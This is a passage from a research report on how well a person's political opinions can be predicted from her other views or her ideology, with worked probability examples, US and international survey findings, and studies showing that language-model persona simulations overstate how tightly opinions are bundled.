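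Marble and Tyler conclude that idiosyncratic preferences dominate public opinion. Their test alone cannot establish this, because each person answered each question only once. Some of the wrong predictions are probably due to instability in people's answers, and no amount of information about their real views would remove those errors. The decomposition suggests that idiosyncratic preferences and instability contribute about equally to the wrong predictions.

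### From known answers to a guess

The decomposition allows a rough estimate of how often an assistant would guess a user's opinion correctly. For simplicity, the illustrative calculation below assumes that every issue splits the public evenly and has the same weight, and that all three terms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It rounds the shares to 1/7 for ideology, 3/7 for idiosyncratic preferences and 3/7 for instability.

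The assistant has to predict the user's stable preference on childcare, which is her view without any instability. This preference is the sum of her ideology, with variance 1/7, and her personal deviation, with variance 3/7. Its variance is therefore 4/7, and its standard deviation is √(4/7), or about 0.756.

The chance that two normally distributed quantities fall on the same side of their averages depends only on their correlation *r*:

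*chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π*

With no correlation the chance is 50%, and with a perfect correlation it is 100%.

Suppose first that the assistant knows one answer, about guns. This answer and the preference on childcare share only ideology, so their covariance is 1/7, or 0.143. Dividing by the two standard deviations (1 for the answer and 0.756 for the preference) gives a correlation of 0.143 / 0.756 = 0.189. The arcsine of 0.189 is 0.190. Dividing that by π gives 0.061, and adding 0.5 gives 0.561, so the guess is right about 56% of the time.

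Knowing more answers helps because the deviations and errors in them partly cancel out. In an average of *n* answers, ideology contributes 1/7 to the variance, and everything else contributes 6/7 divided by *n*. With four answers, the variance of the average is 0.143 + 0.214 = 0.357, and its standard deviation is 0.598. The correlation is 0.143 / (0.598 × 0.756) = 0.316, and the chance of a correct guess is 60%. With ten answers, the correlation is 0.395 and the chance is 63%.

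Even with perfect knowledge of the user's ideology, an AI would correctly predict which side of an issue her stable preference falls on only 67% of the time. Ideology accounts for a quarter of the variance in that preference (1/7 out of 4/7), so the correlation is the square root of a quarter, or 0.5. The arcsine of 0.5 is π/6, and dividing that by π gives 1/6, which is added to the 1/2 expected from guessing.

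The assistant could instead ask her about childcare once. Her answer would include her whole stable preference plus some instability. The correlation between the answer and the preference is the square root of 4/7, or 0.756, and the assistant would have a 77% chance of getting her preference right.

| What the assistant knows | Correlation with her stable preference | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
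| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| One answer on another issue | 0.19 | 56% |
| Four answers on other issues | 0.32 | 60% |
| Ten answers on other issues | 0.40 | 63% |
| Her exact ideology | 0.50 | 67% |
| One answer on the issue itself | 0.76 | 77% |

Under these assumptions, a user's answer to one direct question about an issue predicts their opinion on it better than any number of their opinions on other issues. Whether to interrupt the user to ask is a separate decision.

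The result does not depend much on the exact shares. With the 20% ideology share from the three-category version of the survey, a guess based on one other answer is right 58% of the time, and a guess based on the person's exact ideology is right 69% of the time. A spontaneous remark might reflect a person's real view better than a survey answer does. But even if the user's remark about guns expressed her stable preference perfectly, its correlation with her preference on childcare would be 0.25, and the guess would still be right only 58% of the time.

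The formula also gives a result close to Marble and Tyler's. In the ANES, their model used about 25 known answers per person to predict another answer, including the part that changes when the same person is asked again. With 25 known answers, the formula gives a success rate of 61%, which is 11 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 22%. Marble and Tyler found roughly 20%. A person's own earlier answer to the same question would correctly predict which side her next answer falls on only 69% of the time.

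Some of the assumptions overstate how much a user's known opinions would help the assistant predict her other ones. The figures for four and ten answers require the assistant to know how strongly she holds each opinion, but a real conversation may reveal only which side she is on. Opinion on real issues is also often lopsided, so a small shift in probability may not change the best guess. If 64% of people favor public childcare, knowing a user's opinion on one other issue would typically move the probability that she favors it only to about 58% or 70%.

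An assistant may be able to predict a user's unknown opinions better than the average correlation between two randomly chosen issues suggests. Opinions on closely related subjects usually predict each other better, so her views on paid parental leave might be more useful than her views on guns for predicting what she thinks of a related policy. Some people's opinions are also much more tightly bundled than average. And the assistant may know facts about her besides her opinions, such as whether she has small children.

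### Why votes are easier to predict

Some researchers see more order in public opinion. In *Assessing the Structure of Policy Preferences* (2024), Christopher Hare, Benjamin Highton and Bradford Jones found that one or a few scales that summarize many opinions predict votes well. This finding is compatible with the weak results for single issues.

A vote for a candidate is a choice between two packages of positions. A voter who disagrees with her usual party about unemployment benefits may still vote for it because she agrees with it about most other things. Her departures from her ideology partly cancel out across issues because they go in different directions, while the ideology itself shifts her views the same way on every issue.

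The same model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a vote depends equally on a person's stable preferences on 13 issues. The ideological parts of those preferences move together, so their sum has a variance of 13² × 1/7, while the personal deviations are independent, so their sum has a variance of 13 × 3/7. Ideology then explains 13/16, or 81%, of the variation in the total, compared with a quarter for a single preference. Someone who knew a voter's exact ideology would correctly predict her vote about 86% of the time, but her view on any one of the 13 issues only 67% of the time.

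Party loyalty probably makes real votes even more predictable, since many people vote for the same party whatever its candidate proposes. But an assistant explaining a single childcare measure could be nearly certain which party a user will vote for and still have little idea what she thinks of the measure.

Accurate predictions of votes also do not show that voters think in ideological terms. In most elections, the candidate closer to a voter's general ideology is also closer to her on most individual issues, so her vote does not show which of the two mattered to her. Douglas Ahler and Broockman ran an experiment that separated the two. According to Broockman and Lauderdale's summary, only 30% of voters preferred a candidate who matched their broad ideology over one who matched their particular mix of views.

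### One dimension or two

A single left-right scale may be too crude. A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal abortion looks inconsistent on that scale, but consistent when economic and social questions are scored separately. If most idiosyncratic preferences were like this, an assistant could predict them by keeping two scores for each user.

Lauderdale and colleagues found some support for this. Adding a second dimension to their model raised the ideology share from 14% to 24%, while instability stayed the same. The second dimension therefore explained part of what had looked like idiosyncratic preferences. Marble and Tyler, however, found that extra dimensions did not improve their predictions of the public's hidden answers, and made those predictions worse in the CCES.

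Researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions that people's opinions share from constraint, which is how much those dimensions explain the opinions. The number of dimensions and the strength of constraint can vary independently, which they compare to the difference between how many variables a regression has and how much those variables explain. On their evidence, Americans' opinions have one dimension and weak constraint.

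The two tests also measure different things. Lauderdale and colleagues estimated how much of the variation across the sample a second dimension explains. Marble and Tyler tested whether a second dimension helps predict an individual's hidden answers, which requires a good estimate of that person's position on it. A few answers may not be enough for that estimate, and the model may then overfit, meaning that it fits accidental patterns in those answers. A second dimension could therefore exist in the population and still not help predict one person's opinions.

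The studies also used different data. Their surveys covered different issues, and Marble and Tyler reduced every question to two possible answers, while Lauderdale and colleagues kept up to seven, which preserve more information about how far people want to go. Marble and Tyler got similar results when they scored the probabilities their model assigned instead of counting correct guesses, so the scoring method does not explain the disagreement. Their type of model can also find many dimensions, since similar models of Netflix film ratings can use 30 to 60 before overfitting becomes a problem.

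In Belgium, Mongrain and Walgrave always needed at least two dimensions to describe citizens' answers, but the additional ones explained little. In the most popular Dutch version, the first dimension accounted for 14% of the variation and four dimensions together for about 32%. The first was mostly about immigration and the second mostly about the environment. The third and fourth mixed unrelated subjects and had no obvious meaning. The researchers did not test their dimensions on hidden answers, so some of that 32% might not help predict them.

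The hidden-answer test is more relevant to an assistant, which must guess opinions it has not seen. Even on the more generous estimate, an assistant that used a second dimension would still need to ask. With an ideology share of 24%, the earlier formula gives it a 73% chance of guessing a user's preference even if it knew her exact position on both dimensions, compared with 77% from one direct question.

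### What an average conceals

Someone with strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others can score near the middle of a left-right scale. Broockman argues that this happens because an ideology score measures how consistently a person takes one side, and is a poor guide to how extreme their position is on any particular issue.

He illustrates the problem with an imaginary district of five voters and five issues. Each voter has a mix of liberal and conservative views, but on every issue a majority takes the liberal side. A legislator who follows the majority will cast five liberal votes. On an ideological scale she will look far more liberal than all her constituents, even though she voted as most of them wanted each time. To look more representative, she would have to vote against the majority on a couple of issues, and it would not matter which.

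In Broockman's survey, respondents chose from seven concrete policies on each issue. The third and fifth matched the typical positions of the Democratic and Republican parties, the fourth lay between them, and the two at each end were more extreme than either party. On a typical issue, about 45% of the public chose one of the extreme policies and only 18% chose the middle one. Yet when Broockman averaged each person's answers, most people's averages were near the middle.

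He also calculated ideology scores from a separate set of 21 yes-or-no questions, using a standard statistical method. People in the middle of the scale chose at least as many extreme policies as people at the ends, so the scores did not measure moderation. An assistant that labeled users in the middle "moderate" would record only that their views were mixed, not which views were liberal and which were conservative.

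Fowler and his colleagues replied in *Moderates* that a mix of liberal and conservative answers can also come from a true centrist. For example, a centrist may oppose raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and also oppose cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. Her views are consistent, and someone who knew she was a centrist could have predicted both answers.

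To find out how common such people are, Fowler and colleagues applied their sorting method to CCES surveys of more than 280,000 people from 2012 to 2018. They classified 73% of respondents as ideological, meaning that a position on the left-right scale described those respondents' answers better than the alternatives did.

Broockman and Lauderdale object that the model can place ideological voters anywhere along a line, but can place voters with other real opinions only near a single point. If libertarians occupy that point, people with the opposite combination of views do not fit there. The model places many of them near the middle of the line and counts them as moderates.

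Broockman and Lauderdale tested this on simulated voters whose views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to one another. The model classified three-quarters of them as ideological. They also generated artificial answers with the same correlations between questions as the real surveys, but drew all the respondents from a single type. The model still put about the same share in the ideological group as it had with the real data. The 73% figure is therefore poor evidence of how many Americans have opinions that an assistant could infer from a left-right score.

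This criticism does not prove that centrists are few. A yes-or-no question cannot identify a moderate position, because it groups moderates with everyone else on one side of a dividing line. Broockman's seven-point questions measure moderation more directly, although his results depend on which policies he labeled extreme. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking people detailed questions about many issues and repeating them later, which would help separate lasting views from careless answers.

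Even Fowler and his colleagues acknowledge that people who fit the left-right scale still have idiosyncratic views on particular issues, and that a person's past answer to a question predicts her next answer to it better than her average ideology does.

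## Whose opinions are more tightly bundled, and when

The ideology share of 14% is for the average respondent in one American survey. Opinions are more tightly bundled among people who follow politics closely, and bundling has increased in the United States since the 1970s. In much of the world, the American pairing of cultural and economic conservatism hardly exists or is reversed, with cultural conservatives leaning left on the economy. An assistant that applies one rule to all its users will therefore misjudge many of them.

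### Knowledge and engagement

Lauderdale and colleagues split their respondents into two halves by their scores on eight factual questions about politics, and estimated a separate left-right scale for each. Ideology explained 23% of the variation in answers in the high-knowledge half and 12% in the low-knowledge half, with a 95% interval of 6 to 16 points for the difference. Instability accounted for 38% and 51% respectively, and idiosyncratic preferences for the remaining 39% and 37%. People who know more about politics therefore give steadier and more ideological answers, but idiosyncratic preferences explain about the same share of the variation in both groups.

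These shares can replace the averages in the earlier worked example. In the high-knowledge half, a person's stable preference has a variance of 0.62 (0.23 from ideology plus 0.39). The correlation between ideology and the preference is therefore the square root of 0.23 / 0.62, or 0.61. An assistant that knew such a user's exact ideology would correctly guess her side of an issue 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the average respondent.

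| What the assistant knows | Chance of a correct guess, low-knowledge half | Chance of a correct guess, high-knowledge half |
|---|---|---|
| One answer on another issue | 55% | 59% |
| Ten answers on other issues | 62% | 68% |
| Her exact ideology | 66% | 71% |
| One answer on the issue itself | 75% | 79% |

Asking directly is still the best option in both halves. Knowledge matters most when the assistant has many of a user's opinions.

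The calculation assumes that every issue is equally informative, which is wrong for guns in particular. Opinions on guns and labor unions were the best predictors of other opinions in the low-knowledge half but among the worst in the high-knowledge half. If the user in the running example knows a lot about politics, her opinions are generally easier to predict, but her remark about guns is a poor basis for predicting them.

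Marble and Tyler's test on hidden answers shows a similar difference. They repeated it on ANES respondents who called themselves liberal or conservative, excluding moderates and people who only leaned one way. For this group, adding a left-right position raised accuracy on the hidden answers from a baseline of 60% to 73%. This eliminated about a third of the baseline's errors, compared with a fifth for the public as a whole and two-thirds for politicians.

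Marble and Tyler also found more constraint among Republicans than Democrats, among conservatives than liberals, and among people who were older, richer, better educated or more involved in politics. When they fitted their model to the whole public, the gain in accuracy for conservatives and Republicans came close to the gain for politicians. The gain was smaller when they fitted the model to conservatives alone, because conservatives differ more from everyone else than from one another. If a user says she is conservative, an assistant may therefore learn little more by trying to work out how conservative she is.

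### Knowing "what goes with what"

General political knowledge is an imperfect guide to constraint. Someone can know how long a senator's term is without knowing which party wants to spend more on childcare, and Converse thought it was the second kind of knowledge that tied opinions together. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, measured that kind separately. They used American and British surveys in which the same people, in at least two interviews, placed themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. A respondent counted as knowing what goes with what on an issue if she placed the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews.

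In the American survey of 1972 to 1976, the researchers averaged each person's answers to four economic questions. The correlation between the 1972 and 1976 averages was 0.88 among people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four questions and 0.36 among those who got none right. General knowledge made far less difference, with correlations of 0.57 in the bottom fifth and 0.67 in the top fifth. Across six surveys with four economic questions each, the average correlation rose from 0.34 for people with no correct placements to 0.82 for people with four.

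The opinions of people who did not know where the candidates stood remained unstable even after averaging, which is hard to explain if, as Achen argues, much of the instability comes from the questions.

Freeder and colleagues studied how long opinions last, not how well one predicts another. They found that people had stable views mainly on issues where they knew the parties' positions and agreed with their own party. Some may have adopted the party's position, while others may have cared about the issue first and then found out which party agreed with them. The researchers do not try to separate these explanations. Either way, the people with the steadiest opinions tend to be those whose opinions fit a party's bundle.

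That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that most stable variation is idiosyncratic. This may be partly because averages hide firm opinions that point in opposite directions, and people who could not place the parties often gave extreme answers in both directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Freeder and colleagues found the same pattern for single questions and for other measures of stability. They also found exceptions. Opinions on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools were moderately stable even among people who did not know where the parties stood.

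In American surveys from 1972 to 2012, somewhat less than half of respondents, on average, could correctly place both the parties and the candidates on an issue. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. This knowledge also varies by issue within a person, and the same respondent was more likely to keep her position on an issue where she could place the parties. If a user mentions which party backs a childcare measure, that is a better sign that her view of it may follow a party line than her knowledge of gun politics would be.

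### How voters can sort without changing their minds

American parties have moved apart since the 1970s. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) used ANES surveys from 1972 to 2004 to test whether voters' opinions have also become more tightly bundled. They calculated the correlations between opinions on 47 issues in each survey year and fitted a trend line to each pair of issues. They did the same for each issue's correlation with party and with how liberal or conservative people called themselves.

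| | Average correlation | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and party | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Issue and liberal-conservative label | 0.22 | +0.04 |
| Two issues | 0.15 | +0.02 |

Over 32 years, the trends amount to an increase of about 0.16 in the correlation between people's position on an issue and their party, but only 0.06 in the correlation between their positions on two issues. The average correlation was 0.23 for two issues in the same broad area, such as economic policy, and 0.12 for issues in different areas.

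Baldassarri and Gelman attribute the difference to sorting. As the parties became easier to tell apart, voters moved to the party that matched the opinions they already had. This can strengthen the link between party and opinions without changing how the opinions relate to each other. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, everyone first picks a party by flipping a coin. After sorting, people with consistent views join the matching party, while people with mixed views still split evenly.

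| Opinions | People | Republicans before sorting | Republicans after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose gun laws and public childcare | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Oppose gun laws, favor childcare | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Favor gun laws, oppose childcare | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Favor both | 30 | 15 | 0 |

Nobody changes an opinion, so the correlation between the two issues stays at 0.2. The correlation between party and each issue rises from zero to 0.6, because 80% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats now oppose gun laws, and the same is true of childcare.

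The example also shows a problem with using one opinion to guess a user's party and then using the party to guess another opinion. Suppose an assistant knows only that a user opposes gun laws. It calculates that she is 80% likely to be a Republican, and that 80% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats oppose public childcare. From these figures it estimates a 68% chance that she opposes public childcare (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). The true figure is 60%, since 30 of the 50 opponents of gun laws oppose it. The assistant assumed she was typical of whichever party she belongs to, but the ten Democrats who oppose gun laws all favor public childcare. An assistant should therefore use the measured relation between two opinions where it can, rather than infer the user's party first.

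A label the user has stated is better evidence, but in 2004 it was still a weak guide to particular opinions. That year, 85% of Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or departed from the conservative position on at least one of abortion, affirmative action and government health insurance. Almost 90% of Democrats either did not call themselves liberal or departed from the liberal position on at least one of these issues.

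### What has changed since 2004

The connections between people's opinions on different issues grew only slowly up to 2004 but then strengthened sharply, with the biggest jump in 2012. Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy found this by extending Baldassarri and Gelman's analysis to 2016, and Kozlowski described the results in the Niskanen Center podcast *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* (2019). The increase came before Donald Trump ran for president, so he cannot have started it. It also reached people without a college education and people who paid little attention to politics.

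*Constrained Citizens?* (Hare 2021) supports a similar conclusion with a different method. Hare fitted a single left-right dimension to the answers of 24,059 ANES respondents from 1980 to 2016 and let the weight of each issue change over time. None of the 15 issues became less closely tied to the dimension, and several became more so, including gun control, health insurance and the environment. Abortion was almost unrelated to it in the 1980s, but by 2016 it was about as closely tied to it as defense spending was.

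In 2016, the least politically engaged third of respondents had opinions on abortion, health insurance and the environment that were about as tightly bundled as those of the most engaged third in the 1980s and 1990s. But Hare found that nearly all the increase in bundling was among people who could tell which party was further left. This fits Freeder and colleagues' results, and suggests that clearer differences between the parties mostly affect the opinions of people who notice those differences.

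The low estimates of constraint already include much of this growth, because Marble and Tyler's surveys date from 2012 and the interviews behind the 14% ideology share took place in early 2014. The jump that Kozlowski described is therefore no reason to revise them, but later changes might be. In the 2014 data, a person's left-right position barely helped to predict their opinion on immigration. Hare found that the link between immigration opinions and the left-right dimension grew from minimal to modest between 2012 and 2016, so an assistant that relied on the 2014 result could now underestimate it.

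The highest figures come from the 2020 ANES. In *Peak Polarization?*, Abramowitz (2021) compared it with earlier surveys and found that the correlation between party and the liberal-conservative label had risen from 0.36 in 1984 to 0.68. The correlations of party and label with answers to single questions about social welfare rose from 0.14–0.24 to 0.52–0.56. A user who tells an assistant her party now reveals much more about her opinions than she would have in the 1980s, but even a correlation of 0.56 leaves 69% of the variation in answers unexplained.

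Abramowitz also combined the 2020 questions into six scales, for social welfare, culture, racial justice, immigration, guns and climate change. These scales correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.76, compared with Baldassarri and Gelman's average of 0.12 for issues in different areas. The two results are not directly comparable, because each scale combines three to eleven questions, which raises the correlations. If single questions correlate at 0.23 within an area and 0.12 between areas, averages of six questions per area correlate at 6 × 0.12 / (1 + 5 × 0.23), or about 0.33. With an unlimited number of questions, the correlation would be 0.52.

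Most of the gap between 0.12 and Abramowitz's lower correlations could therefore come from combining questions, but his higher ones probably reflect a real increase in constraint. His choice of issues also raises the correlations somewhat, since he left out subjects such as trade, on which the parties did not clearly differ. A scale built from eleven questions about immigration contains far more information than a passing remark to an assistant does.

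Data from 2024 also suggest that constraint has risen, but they don't show by how much. In *Factions and Parties in a Polarized Era*, Ensley and Morris (2025) used ANES surveys from 1992 to 2024 to sort Americans into groups with similar answers. The most left-leaning group grew the most, and Democratic voters became more alike in their views, especially after 2012. They are now about as alike as Republican voters, so the partisan difference in constraint that Marble and Tyler found in 2012 may have narrowed.

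But Ensley and Morris needed at least six groups to describe the electorate, and only some of them match a party's bundle. Members of one group, the Nationalists, favor more spending on the poor and on Social Security than the average respondent, but are more opposed to affirmative action. Another group, the Libertarians, leans right on health care and jobs and left on abortion and gay rights. The study can't update the 2014 ideology share, because sorting people into groups doesn't measure how well one opinion predicts another. Even if the average American's share had since risen to 23%, the 2014 figure for the high-knowledge half, a guess about one opinion based on another would be right only about 59% of the time.

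### Bundles that point the other way

Americans who hold traditional views on cultural matters tend to favor free markets, especially if they follow politics. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) checked whether this holds elsewhere, using World Values Survey answers from about 326,000 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. They compared three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's place in the workforce) with two economic ones (on social welfare and on private or government ownership of business).

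The average correlation within nations was slightly negative for all six pairs of cultural and economic views. Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural views went with right-wing economic views in 7% to 21% of nations and with left-wing economic views in 34% to 58%. In the remaining nations, the correlation was too close to zero to tell. In formerly communist countries, right-wing cultural views went with left-wing economic views in 52% to 84% of them and with right-wing economic views, as in the United States, in 7% at most.

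Malka and colleagues suggest that many people choose between protection and freedom rather than between right and left. Someone who values security may want traditional norms to protect her way of life and the state to protect her income. People who gave more weight to security and tradition leaned right on culture and left on economics, as did people with less education or lower incomes. This tendency can be overridden when people learn from political debate that cultural and economic conservatism belong together. The researchers found this American pattern mostly among politically engaged people in developed countries with relatively liberal sexual norms, and even there it was weak.

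An assistant used around the world does worse when two opinions correlate in the opposite direction from what it assumes than when they correlate weakly. Suppose that opinions on abortion and social spending each split a country evenly and have a correlation of −0.1. An assistant trained mostly on American politics would assume that opponents of abortion also oppose social spending, and it would be right 45% of the time, worse than a coin flip. The opposite assumption would be right only 55% of the time. The assistant gains most from dropping the American assumption, and little from replacing it with a local stereotype.

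Bundles can also loosen over time, so a rule for predicting people's opinions that was fitted to one election may be out of date by the next. Freeder and colleagues estimated that about 60% of people in Britain had reasonably stable opinions on economic policy in the mid-1990s, but only about 40% did by the end of the decade, when the parties had moved closer together.

### People who discuss politics with an assistant

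If the people who discuss politics with an assistant are unusually interested in politics, survey averages will underestimate how predictable their opinions are. Nobody seems to have measured whether these users' opinions are more tightly bundled than the general public's.

Indirect evidence points in both directions. People who volunteer for political activities, such as the users of the Belgian online tool, tend to know more about politics, but the gap can be small. The Americans who returned for Broockman's second interview scored only 0.15 standard deviations higher on political knowledge than those who dropped out. On the other hand, a committed partisan may not need help with a ballot measure, because her party has already told her how to vote. Someone who asks an assistant to weigh the arguments may do so because she doesn't know which opinions usually go together, or because she knows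 and isn't persuaded. How tightly opinions are bundled could also differ between users who want to argue about politics and users who want a measure explained.

The answer would make little difference for a single remark, even if every user belonged to the high-knowledge half of the 2014 sample. It would matter more for a user profile with ten opinions, where the success rate would be 68% instead of 63%. A company could find out by asking a sample of consenting users a dozen policy questions, repeating the questions a few weeks later, and comparing the users' ideology share with that of a national sample.

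## How language models fill in opinions they have not been told

An assistant that guesses what a user thinks about public childcare relies on what its language model learned from text about which opinions go together, since it rarely has a measured correlation to use. Researchers can measure these learned connections by asking a model to fill in surveys as particular people and comparing its answers with those people's actual answers. Models often get the direction of a connection right but make it much too strong. As a result, simulated populations are more ideological than real ones, and simulated people have few opinions that their profiles don't predict.

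### Answering a survey as someone else

Persona prompting means describing a person to a language model and asking it to answer as that person. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, wrote 14,000 descriptions from the records of participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. One example describes a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town who has a paid job and says she copes on her present income. It also lists how much she identifies with 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. The model then gets a single question, such as how worried she is about climate change, and has to pick one of the survey's answer options.

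Because each description comes from a real person who answered the same questions, researchers can check whether each simulated answer matches that person's answer. They can also check whether the simulated answers, taken together, vary and correlate as real people's answers do. Over-constraint is a failure on the second test, in which simulated answers are more strongly correlated across issues than real people's answers.

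### How much too strong the connections are

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave 28 language models demographic traits and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They used two measures of constraint, meaning how strongly opinions on one question predict opinions on others.

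The first measure is the largest share of the variation in the answers that a single line can capture. If all 52 questions correlate at 0.1, that share is 12%, and if they correlate at 0.3, it is 31%. The second measure uses the determinant of the correlation table, a number that is 1 when no answers are correlated and 0 when some answers completely determine another.

The simulated publics had much higher constraint than the real one. Barrie and Cerina then controlled for the persona traits, which in effect compares people who share a profile. Constraint fell far more among the simulated people than among the real ones, so the models' bundles depended more on demographics. The models also exaggerated the main dimension of opinion and missed smaller ones. A model that misses the second dimension will tend to classify libertarians as moderates.

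In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) focused on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to American surveys. The table shows their results as multiples of the human figures, so 1 would be a perfect match.

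| | Qwen3.8-27B (three surveys) | Gemma 4 26B (three surveys) | GPT-6.1 Sol (one survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinions within each party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variation explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

These gaps are too large for chance to explain. When Bang and colleagues compared two separate groups of real respondents, the correlations between unrelated issues differed by at most 8%, and the variation explained by party differed by at most 20%.

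If opinions on two issues correlate at 0.1 among real people, a model that inflates the correlation 4.6 times would raise it to 0.46. One opinion would then explain 21% of the variation in the other, instead of 1%.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, did worst on every measure, but the comparison is not quite fair. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, so it could make its answers consistent, while the other two models answered each question separately. It also took only one of the three surveys, on which the other models inflated the correlations by factors of 1.7 and 2.8. The results give no reason to expect that more capable models will solve the problem on their own.

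A simulated survey can have the right percentages for each question and still overstate the correlation between unrelated issues. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that the totals for every question matched those of real respondents. On the survey that all three models took, unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as correlated as they should have been in Qwen's answers and 2.4 times in Gemma's.

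Over-constraint also appears outside the United States and in personas with no stated party or left-right position. Suchecki and Florès gave such personas to two small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and asked 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, income redistribution, climate change and religion. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models could not refer to their earlier answers.

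To measure how closely the 15 answers were connected, the researchers calculated an effective number of dimensions. For *n* questions, it can be written as:

*effective dimensions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average squared correlation)*

The number of effective dimensions ranges from 1, if answers to the 15 questions are perfectly correlated, to 15, if they are uncorrelated. Real people's answers had 9.7 effective dimensions, Gemini's had 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's had 5.3. These figures imply a typical correlation between two answers of about 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. One answer from a simulated European therefore explains about 13% or 14% of the variation in another, compared with 4% for a real European.

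Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had models simulate people choosing between pairs of policy proposals, as 3,268 real adults in Chile, France and Brazil had done. They then placed the real and simulated people on a map according to their choices. The simulated people's positions had only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance of the real people's. This measures how much people differ rather than how closely their opinions are connected, but it also shows that individual differences largely disappeared in the simulations.

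### The typical answer for a profile

A model can predict individuals' opinions well and still produce a simulated public whose opinions are too strongly correlated. In the first invented example in this report, 70% of people who oppose stricter gun laws also oppose public childcare, compared with 30% of people who support such laws. If a model is given only a person's view on guns, it will be right most often by always predicting the more likely view on childcare. It will then be right for 70% of people, the highest accuracy possible with that information. But in its simulated public, everyone who opposes stricter gun laws also opposes public childcare, and no one who supports those laws does, so the correlation rises from 0.4 to 1.

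Suchecki and Florès found that models behave somewhat like this. They calculated how much of the variation in answers could be explained by the 31 facts in a profile, and expressed all their results as a share of the variation among real people.

| | Explained by the profile | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 19% | 81% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 26% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 15% | 62% |

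For real people, the leftover 81% of the variation includes idiosyncratic preferences, personal experiences and random error. The models produce little variation in its place, and repeating the questions adds little more. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the leftover human variation. These differences were random, so they did not give any persona a lasting opinion of its own.

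Real people could look less predictable simply because surveys measure their opinions badly. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for a typical question, more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers would have to be noise for people to be as predictable as GPT-5-mini. In Broockman's American survey, instability accounted for 45% of the variation.

Typical answers are only part of the explanation. If a model gave the average human answer for every profile, its answers would vary between profiles as much as people's do, which is 19% of the total variation among people, and would not vary within a profile. The two models produced 2.4 and 3.2 times as much variation between profiles, so they also exaggerated the differences. On whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, the models' answers varied more between profiles than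 real people's answers varied in total.

The models also overestimated how interested people are in politics. In Gemini's simulations, 80% of Europeans were "quite interested" in politics, and in GPT-5-mini's, 89% were, compared with 33% of the real participants. More than half of the real participants were hardly or not at all interested. People who pay little attention to politics tend to have loosely bundled opinions, so rarely simulating them may be another reason a model overestimates bundling.

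### Which facts the models use

The models gave the most weight to the fact in a profile that was closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini answered whether a person felt responsible for reducing climate change, the value "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the variation in answers that the profile explained. Among real people it accounted for 25%, less than the country they lived in. For support for reducing income differences, the value of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in people's. Someone can believe strongly in equal treatment and still think redistribution is unfair, but the model usually linked belief in equal treatment to support for redistribution.

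For each question, the researchers then withheld the three facts that GPT-5-mini relied on most from 1,000 personas, either by deleting them or by marking them "not recorded". The variation that the profile explained fell by about half, but the 28 remaining facts explained more than they had when the model could see the full profile (23% of human variation, up from 18%). In an earlier run that removed facts one at a time, the second-strongest fact became the strongest on 13 of the 15 questions once the first was gone.

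When the model had less information, its answers became less varied. The share of personas given the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%, on average. The model could return only an answer option, so it could not indicate that information was missing.

This suggests how a remark about guns could affect an answer about childcare. If the only opinion in a user's profile is about gun laws, that opinion may be the closest cue available, even though it is a poor one. This is an extrapolation from Suchecki and Florès's results, since they did not test assistants with user profiles.

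The cause of these tendencies is less clear. One conjecture is that models learn how opinions go together from text by people who write about politics, then apply those connections to everyone. These writers are probably more engaged than average, and engaged people have more tightly bundled opinions. None of the three studies of over-constraint tested this explanation.

Another possible cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward responses that people rate highly. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that it makes a model's output less diverse, but they do not claim that it caused their results. Lyman et al. (2025) studied its effects more directly by comparing versions of six open models with and without it. They found that preference training changes simulated attitudes in predictable ways, but this does not show whether it strengthens the connections between those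 attitudes.

### People whose profiles do not fit

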